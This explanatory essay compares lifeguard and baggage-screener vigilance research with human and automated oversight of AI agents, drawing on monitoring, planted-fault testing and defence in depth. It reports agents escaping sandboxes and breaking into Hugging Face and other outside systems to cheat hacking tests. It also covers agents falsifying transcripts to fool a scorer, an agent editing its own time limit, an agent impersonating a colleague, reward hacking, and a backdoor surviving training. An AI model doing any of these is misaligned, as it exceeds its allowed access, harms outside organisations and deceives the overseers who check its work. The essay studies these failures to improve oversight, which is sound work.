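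Observers watched the pool for 20 days before the meeting and 14 days after it. Distractions of five seconds or more fell from 10.3 to 3.9 an hour. Guards shifted their gaze between parts of the pool more often, and swimmers' risky acts fell from 91 to 52 an hour.

Many pools use surprise drills, which insurers often require. *The Influence of Simulated Drowning Audits on Lifeguard Surveillance and Swimmer Risk-Taking* (Schwebel, Jones and colleagues, 2011) studied these drills at 14 pools in Birmingham, Alabama. A supervisor arrived unannounced, dropped a dummy into the water and told the guards to rescue it as if it were a person. The supervisor then gave feedback and posted the results for all the guards to read. Student observers in swimwear recorded how guards and swimmers behaved before and after the drill.

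| | Before | About 3 days after | About a month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard looking at assigned area | 84% | 93% | 95% |
| Shifts of gaze per minute | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Risky acts by swimmers per hour, adjusted for numbers present | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Neither study had a control group. Guards may have become more attentive as the summer went on, or swimmers may have calmed down for other reasons. The researchers who ran the drills say they had too few pools to leave half of them without drills.

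More importantly, neither study measured detection. The supervisor told the guards about the dummy before the drill, so the drill tested how they carried out a rescue, not whether they would have noticed someone in trouble. Looking at the right area more often should help, but a guard can look straight at a drowning person without noticing anything wrong. The 500 manikin tests that Laxton and Crundall describe measured detection better because the guards had no warning.

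The equivalent of the dummy drill for a person overseeing AI is to tell them that an agent has gone wrong and see whether they can stop it. That is worth practising, but it would have shown little about Vasquez's main problem. To test whether overseers notice a fault, testers have to hide it among normal work.

### Planted faults

Airport screening software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, bomb or other threat to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener does not report it, the system records a miss. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, many airports use this method, called threat image projection, to measure how well their screeners detect threats.

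Planted threats may also improve detection. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. With planted images, screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback on their misses.

One main weakness of the method is that some planted images look artificial, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. A screener might then spot the editing instead of the bomb, and would do worse with a real bomb.

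The other weakness is that a few planted images give only a rough measure of an individual screener's performance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results into large samples and using a large, representative set of threats. If a screener's true detection rate is 80%, the measured rate would typically fall between about 62% and 98% with 20 planted threats, and between about 74% and 86% with 200.

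Researchers have planted faults in AI agents' work, but often to test other AI systems. In *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers added a flaw to experiment designs from published papers and checked whether AI models could find it. People took part only to confirm that the flaws were real and mattered. *CatchBench* (2026) plants known faults in records of real agent runs to compare detection methods. It requires that no method can win just by recognising traces of the insertion, as airport screeners can with test bombs that look artificial.

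Dissanayake and colleagues tested people by planting faults in programs, and Anthropic did so by planting dangerous commands in permission requests. But in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no public test of the staff who review AI agents' work inside the leading AI companies. These companies mostly use AI monitors to check agents' activity and flag anything suspicious, and people review a small selection of the flags. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real agent records.

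Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They cite two precedents in US regulation, the planted images at airports and a rule that clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they do not know. Apollo's business is testing AI systems, so it has an interest in more testing. But the proposal would fill a gap, because a company cannot tell how good its reviewers are from the number of flags they close.

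Tests with planted faults would probably overstate how many faults reviewers catch, because reviewers may pay more attention when they suspect a test. Planted faults can also be easier to catch than natural ones, as Wen and colleagues found with a method for detecting deception. A company could reduce this problem by planting copies of faults that its own agents have produced.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests a check on real faults that would complement these tests. For each fault in an AI system's work, the company would record whether somebody found it during review, between review and use, or only once the work was in use. If people find most faults after review, the review is weak. The record would still omit faults that nobody finds, whereas a tester who plants faults knows how many there are to find.

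### Shorter watches and smaller zones

Rotating lifeguards between posts or giving them regular breaks might help, because detection falls over time. Sharpe and colleagues say their results tentatively support rotation, but they did not compare guards who rotated with guards who stayed at one post. European Union rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but there is not much evidence for where to set the limit. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how detection changes during a session.

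In a survey of over 6,000 lifeguards, 93% said regular breaks made the job easier, according to *Drowning Detection Systems* (2021), a study by the British leisure-industry body ukactive. In focus groups, guards said that changing position also gave them some relief. But guards who feel better don't necessarily detect more, and moving to another chair might help less than a proper rest.

The evidence is better for giving each guard fewer people to watch. In the hour-long animated test, experienced guards caught 79% of drownings among 16 bathers and 46% among 32. Suppose a pool with 32 bathers hires a second guard. If each guard watches half the bathers, they should catch about 79% of drownings. If both watch everyone and their misses are independent, they should catch 1 − 0.54 × 0.54, or about 71%. In practice they would probably catch fewer than that, because both would tend to miss the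 same hard cases. Dividing the pool therefore looks better than having both guards watch all of it, though nobody has tested the two arrangements side by side.

In the survey, 34% of guards said that tasks such as cleaning during a shift made lifeguarding harder, but 30% said they made it easier. Some may welcome a change from a dull task. But a guard who is cleaning isn't watching the water, so the safest way to offer that variety is to have someone else take over the watch first.

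An overseer of AI agents could likewise review in short sessions, handle fewer agents and have no competing deadline. Refusals dropped late in Anthropic's test sessions, which suggests that shorter sessions might help, but no trial has randomly assigned reviewers to long and short sessions.

Some developers already keep the task small. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Choosing a different AI system can also reduce review. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

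Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. This is sensible, but it is based on fieldwork rather than a measured effect.

### Cameras that look for drowning swimmers

Drowning-detection systems use cameras above or below the water and software that sounds an alarm when someone lies still on the bottom. Manufacturers publish stories of rescues, but a guard might have noticed the swimmer without the alarm. In 2019, ukactive ran independent tests of four systems, each at a different pool. Manufacturers sat on the project's advisory group, and ukactive published only combined results for the four systems.

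The testers placed a dummy on the bottom at many points around each pool and timed how long the alarm took to go off. They used the short, torso-shaped dummy that the international standard requires and a more lifelike one the size of an eight-year-old child.

| Dummy | Pool | Found within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Empty | 84% |
| Standard | With swimmers | 82% |
| Child-size | Empty | 85% |
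| Child-size | With swimmers | 66% |

The systems did worst in the most realistic test, which used a child-size dummy with other swimmers in the water. With the standard dummy and swimmers present, the best of the four systems found the dummy every time and the worst found it 46% of the time. Detection was poor in corners, where the systems found the standard dummy in nine of 16 attempts and the child-size one in 25 of 64 when swimmers were present.

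These rates still compare well with those of lifeguards, who found 43% of the manikins within 30 seconds in the tests that Poseidon commissioned. The comparison is only rough because the pools and manikins were different. Still, it suggests that cameras are good at finding motionless bodies, which guards find hardest to see. Cameras help less with a swimmer still struggling at the surface. A guard who notices the struggle can act before the cameras have a motionless body to detect.

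False alarms are the main complaint about detection systems. WIRH's *Assistive Lifeguard Technology* (2023) explains that small children and pool equipment can set off systems that rely on how long an object stays still underwater. The same rule can delay a real alarm, because some people make involuntary movements after they lose consciousness. In ukactive's survey, 64% of the 540 guards who had worked with a detection system agreed that it gave too many false alarms. Some said that colleagues assumed the system was always wrong.

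A system could also make guards less careful. Of the guards who had used one, 17% agreed that they did not concentrate as hard. The true share could be higher, since people may not notice or admit this. Many systems have screens to watch, and guards had no standard advice on how to combine this with scanning the pool. Some split each ten seconds evenly between the two. Guards in a focus group said nobody could check eight screens in ten seconds.

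The ukactive study did not track guards' eyes or measure their detection with and without a system. The cameras could make up for a considerable loss of guards' attention to bodies on the bottom. Suppose guards alone find 43% of these within 30 seconds, and their rate falls to 30% once they have a system that finds 82%. If the guards' misses are independent of the system's, together they find 1 − 0.70 × 0.18, or about 87%. The greater danger is that guards also become less attentive to swimmers at the surface, where the cameras help less.

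Some pools use wearable sensors. Community Rec Magazine, a trade publication, reports on a study of one such system in which 93% of staff surveyed thought it could help save a life. That figure measures staff confidence, not how many drownings the system detects.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detection system gives mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. The international standard, ISO 20380, requires systems to detect at least 80% of test cases and allows an average of five false alarms a day. Suppose a pool opens 360 days a year and a swimmer sinks to the bottom once every five years (an invented figure). Over those five years, a system that just meets the standard would give about 9,000 false alarms and an average of 0.8 real ones, or about one real alarm in every 11,000.

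The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. Let p be the share of agent runs that contain a serious failure, s the share of those failures that the monitor flags, and f the share of normal runs that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real is:

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The table uses invented figures for a million runs, of which 100 contain a serious failure (p = 0.0001).

| Monitor | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
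|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of failures and 1% of normal runs | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flags 100% of failures and 1% of normal runs | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of normal runs | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

Catching every failure barely changes the share of flags that mark real failures, because nearly all the flags come from the 999,900 normal runs. Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% makes that share about nine times as large.

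The monitor in the first row is still useful because it cuts the number of runs a reviewer would have to read to find one failure from about 10,000 to about 112. But the reviewer is still searching for a rare target. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 30% of targets when only one picture in 100 contained one. If reviewers missed the same share of the 90 failures the monitor flagged, they would catch 63 of the original 100.

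False alarms also take much longer to rule out in some jobs than in others. A lifeguard can usually dismiss one with a glance at the right spot, but a reviewer may need half an hour to decide whether a long trace contains a real problem. At that rate, 10,000 flags would take 5,000 hours.

### How companies use AI monitors in 2026

AI companies handle this volume by adding more layers of automation. According to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people read about 50. OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs reach a human reviewer.

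People therefore see about one in 2,000 of Anthropic's flags. A good filter would leave most of the serious cases in those 50, but even a careful reviewer cannot catch failures that the filter removed. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, so outsiders cannot tell how good the filter is.

Monitors can catch problems quickly. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Most of the delay came after that, because stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

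However, monitors do not cover everything that agents do, and a monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Monitors may also be better at recognising old failures than new ones. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study of silent incidents, describes an automated observer that checks daily for known kinds of plausible but false output. This should shorten detection delays, which had lasted up to 60 days. But the observer caught none of four failures that its design had not taken into account. People looking at the output had discovered about 70% of the original incidents, while the automated tests had caught almost none.

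Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they suggest a sensible way to divide the work. Software can repeat known checks every day without lapses in attention, which leaves people more time to look for failures nobody has seen before. This works only if people use that time to look and do not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that all is well.

Researchers are also developing tools that examine the activity inside a model as it works, which could help when its written output gives no sign of a problem. But the internal method that Wen and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on models with ordinary training.

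### Showing the cue that reveals the error

A watcher can also catch more if the evidence is easier to see. Pool operators can move the lights to reduce glare, paint the floor so that a body stands out, or add an underwater camera. The guards in ukactive's survey said a better view, especially of blind spots, was one of the main benefits of detection systems.

Showing an overseer everything an AI agent did can make failures harder to spot, much as extra swimmers in a pool make it harder to spot one who is drowning. Passi and Singh recommend showing selected cues that suit the task and the user, and making it easy to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that runs experiments on its own. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments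 faster. A reader of the final results might never suspect this, but would probably notice a line saying that the agent had tried to change a limit set by the user.

Similar cues could expose some of the failures described earlier. For the fruit flies, a display could warn that every fly had identical data. For the aquarium passes, it could add a label next to the total, where the reader is already looking, to show that the youth price is an estimate. These suggestions are untested, and a designer can choose a cue only for a kind of error they anticipate.

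Experiments show that the choice of cue matters. Boxes around the letters helped people find faint targets in Li, Wolfe and Hulleman's search task. But in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, people recognised 54% of wrong answers whether they saw the list of requirements and assumptions or the ordinary log.

That study could easily have missed a real improvement, because only 24 wrong answers were judged on each display. Researchers would need about 90 independent judgments of wrong answers on each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 74% in the share of errors caught. They would also need to include correct answers, to check that people had not started rejecting more answers whether right or wrong.

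## What limits the harm when the watcher notices too late?

Even with training, drills and better displays, watchers will miss some failures. Pool owners and AI developers can reduce the harm with protections that do not depend on anyone spotting trouble in time.

### Fences and swimming lessons

A fence around a home pool can keep a toddler away from the water while every adult is busy. A three-sided fence runs along the property line and uses the house as the fourth side, so a child can walk out the back door to the pool. A four-sided fence separates the pool from both the house and the yard. The CDC fact sheet *Unintentional Drowning* (2012) reports that a child's risk of drowning is 83% lower with a four-sided fence than with a three-sided one. If the fence accounts for the whole difference, replacing three-sided fences with four-sided ones would prevent 83 of every 100 drownings in those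 pools.

The figure comes from a review by Thompson and Rivara (2000) of case-control studies, which compare cases where a child drowned with similar cases where none did. Families who choose a four-sided fence may also watch their children more closely, which could explain some of the difference. The figure also compares two kinds of fence, so it doesn't show the benefit over having no fence. A fence doesn't protect a child who is already swimming, and it doesn't work when someone props the gate open. The CDC therefore recommends gates that close and latch by themselves.

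Swimming lessons give a child who is already in the water a better chance of staying afloat or reaching the side. The fact sheet cites two case-control studies as evidence that formal lessons reduce the risk of drowning at ages one to four. These studies could overstate the benefit, because parents who book lessons may be more careful in general, or understate it, because children who can swim may spend more time in the water. The CDC advises constant supervision and fences even for children who have had lessons.

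### Limiting what an agent can damage

Restricted permissions are the closest thing to a pool fence for an AI agent. A developer can let an agent read a database but not change it, or cap the amount it can spend. Suppose an agent makes ten wrong payments a year, each for $50,000, and its overseer misses six of them (invented figures). The loss is $300,000. An overseer who missed only one would reduce it to $50,000. A limit of $1,000 per payment would reduce it to $6,000 with the original overseer, provided the agent could not split one payment into 50. But a person would then have to handle every legitimate payment above $1,000, and people who approve many requests often stop reading them.

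Isolation means running an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, so that its mistakes cannot affect outside systems. But an agent with no outside connection cannot look up documentation or install software, so developers often leave a controlled connection open. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes giving agents access to an internal store of software packages for this reason. Some of the agents later used that connection to reach the internet.

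A delay before an irreversible action gives people more time to intervene. A company might hold an agent's payments for a day, or keep deleted files for a month before erasing them. Unlike permissions and isolation, a delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. Some of the silent failures in Wu's system went unnoticed for far longer than most businesses could hold a payment.

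Backups also work only if someone eventually notices the fault, and the backup must be older than the fault. In the 95 failed agent runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others it would not have been, because the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A language model made these judgments, so the numbers are approximate.

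Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo its effects on other systems. In one run, an agent in a simulated software company needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back. A restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made.

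Rollback works better when developers also fix what caused the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also changed the training tasks so the model would not learn the same behaviour again.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use "safety tax" to mean what developers give up to make a system safe, which is often mainly performance. The more they have to give up, the more tempted they are to skip the safety measures. Dung and Mai's extreme example is a rule that nobody may build AI more capable than that of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the rule.

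### How much a second layer adds

Developers can combine several protections so that one stops a failure another misses, an approach called defence in depth. The benefit depends on whether the layers miss the same failures. For two layers:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of failures (0.10 × 0.10). If the second layer misses half of what the first misses, both miss 5% (0.10 × 0.50). The table applies these rates to 1,000 failures.

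| How the misses overlap | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Second misses half of what the first misses | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Both miss exactly the same failures | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Testing each layer separately would give the same result in all three rows, so a developer has to test both layers on the same failures to find out which row applies.

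A weaker second layer can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if it fails in different situations from the first. A second layer that misses 30% of failures, but independently of the first, leaves 3% uncaught, compared with 5% in the middle row. Adding more layers of the same kind may achieve little. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 10%. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincide.

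Dung and Mai then ask how far this problem affects seven methods of training or designing AI systems to be safe, including RLHF. They consider seven conditions that could make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively conclude that many of the methods have the same weaknesses. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

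The analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often the methods fail together. It also leaves out monitoring and other protections that act after training. It is a good reason not to assume the 1% figure, but it does not show what the correct figure is.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, so it was relying heavily on isolation. It had also seen signs of trouble well before the break-in:

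| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the package store as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents using the package store to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
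| July 5 | After the package store crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI shut it down and blocked the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Isolation failed because agents found previously unknown flaws in the package store. Detection partly worked, since people knew by June 27 that agents were misusing the store, but they let the test continue. Better detection alone would not have fixed that. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

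Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

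OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. This was nine days after the agents first got into the production servers, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the sighting in May. At guarded pools, too, bystanders often notice a victim before the lifeguard does.

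The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Isolation and monitoring are not independent if an agent that escapes its sandbox can access the monitor. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal and assumes models may attack the controls.

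### What the logs showed

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. They could have accessed much more, so their narrow goal probably limited the harm more than any protection did.

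The reconstruction depended partly on luck. The agents had used an outside machine as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting the intrusion. It then used AI to analyse the attack in hours rather than days. Restricting what AI systems will do can also hinder defenders. Commercial models had blocked this analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers.

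OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

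In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, for instance by making it show a different command from the one they ran. The falsifications were small and were meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read the transcripts, but they could also have fooled a human reader. A log is much better evidence if the agent cannot alter it.

The data also missed a small fraction of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

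Their investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13 and excluded OpenAI's response, so neither their report nor OpenAI's gives an independent account of why staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### Four incidents that nobody noticed at the time

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on July 23 and found three break-ins the next day, the earliest from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January. Anthropic took about three months to discover the April break-in and about seven for the January one.

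The isolation failed more simply than at OpenAI. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense". The break-ins happened in seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, so there was time to intervene. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

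By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic has not named the organisations. It published the transcript of one incident but withheld others to protect the organisations involved.

In the published case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security system, which was unaffected by Anthropic's mistake, removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

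In another incident, the model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. This safeguard was unreliable, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment also shows how layers can share a weakness. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic tested whether new monitors would have caught the incident, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed it because it accepted the same false claim. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably, though Anthropic was testing them on incidents it already knew about.

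People made a similar mistake. The logs were good evidence of what the models did, but not of why they did it. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had described the internet as a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The transcripts were also hard to search. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 of them but missed the group that contained the January incident. A second review scanned about 481 million. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude may have shared some blind spots with the other Claude models whose work it was reviewing. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents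 independently.

### What the developers changed

Both companies tightened isolation after the incidents, and both got less work done as a result. OpenAI at first blocked all outside connections from the affected research environment, and later stopped all use of the model mainly responsible. Anthropic paused some tests and kept its riskier training tasks on hold for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default, and to confirm before each test that the connection is closed.

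However, some tests need internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left it on for a test in late July 2026. AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the institute's findings, quoted in Willison (2026). None succeeded, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. But without isolation, the outcome depended largely on how well the targets could defend themselves.

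Other changes take much less effort. Many of the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to tell the model which systems are off limits. Developers could also give agents a way to report that a task is impossible and stop. This would take little effort, though it might prevent only some of these failures.
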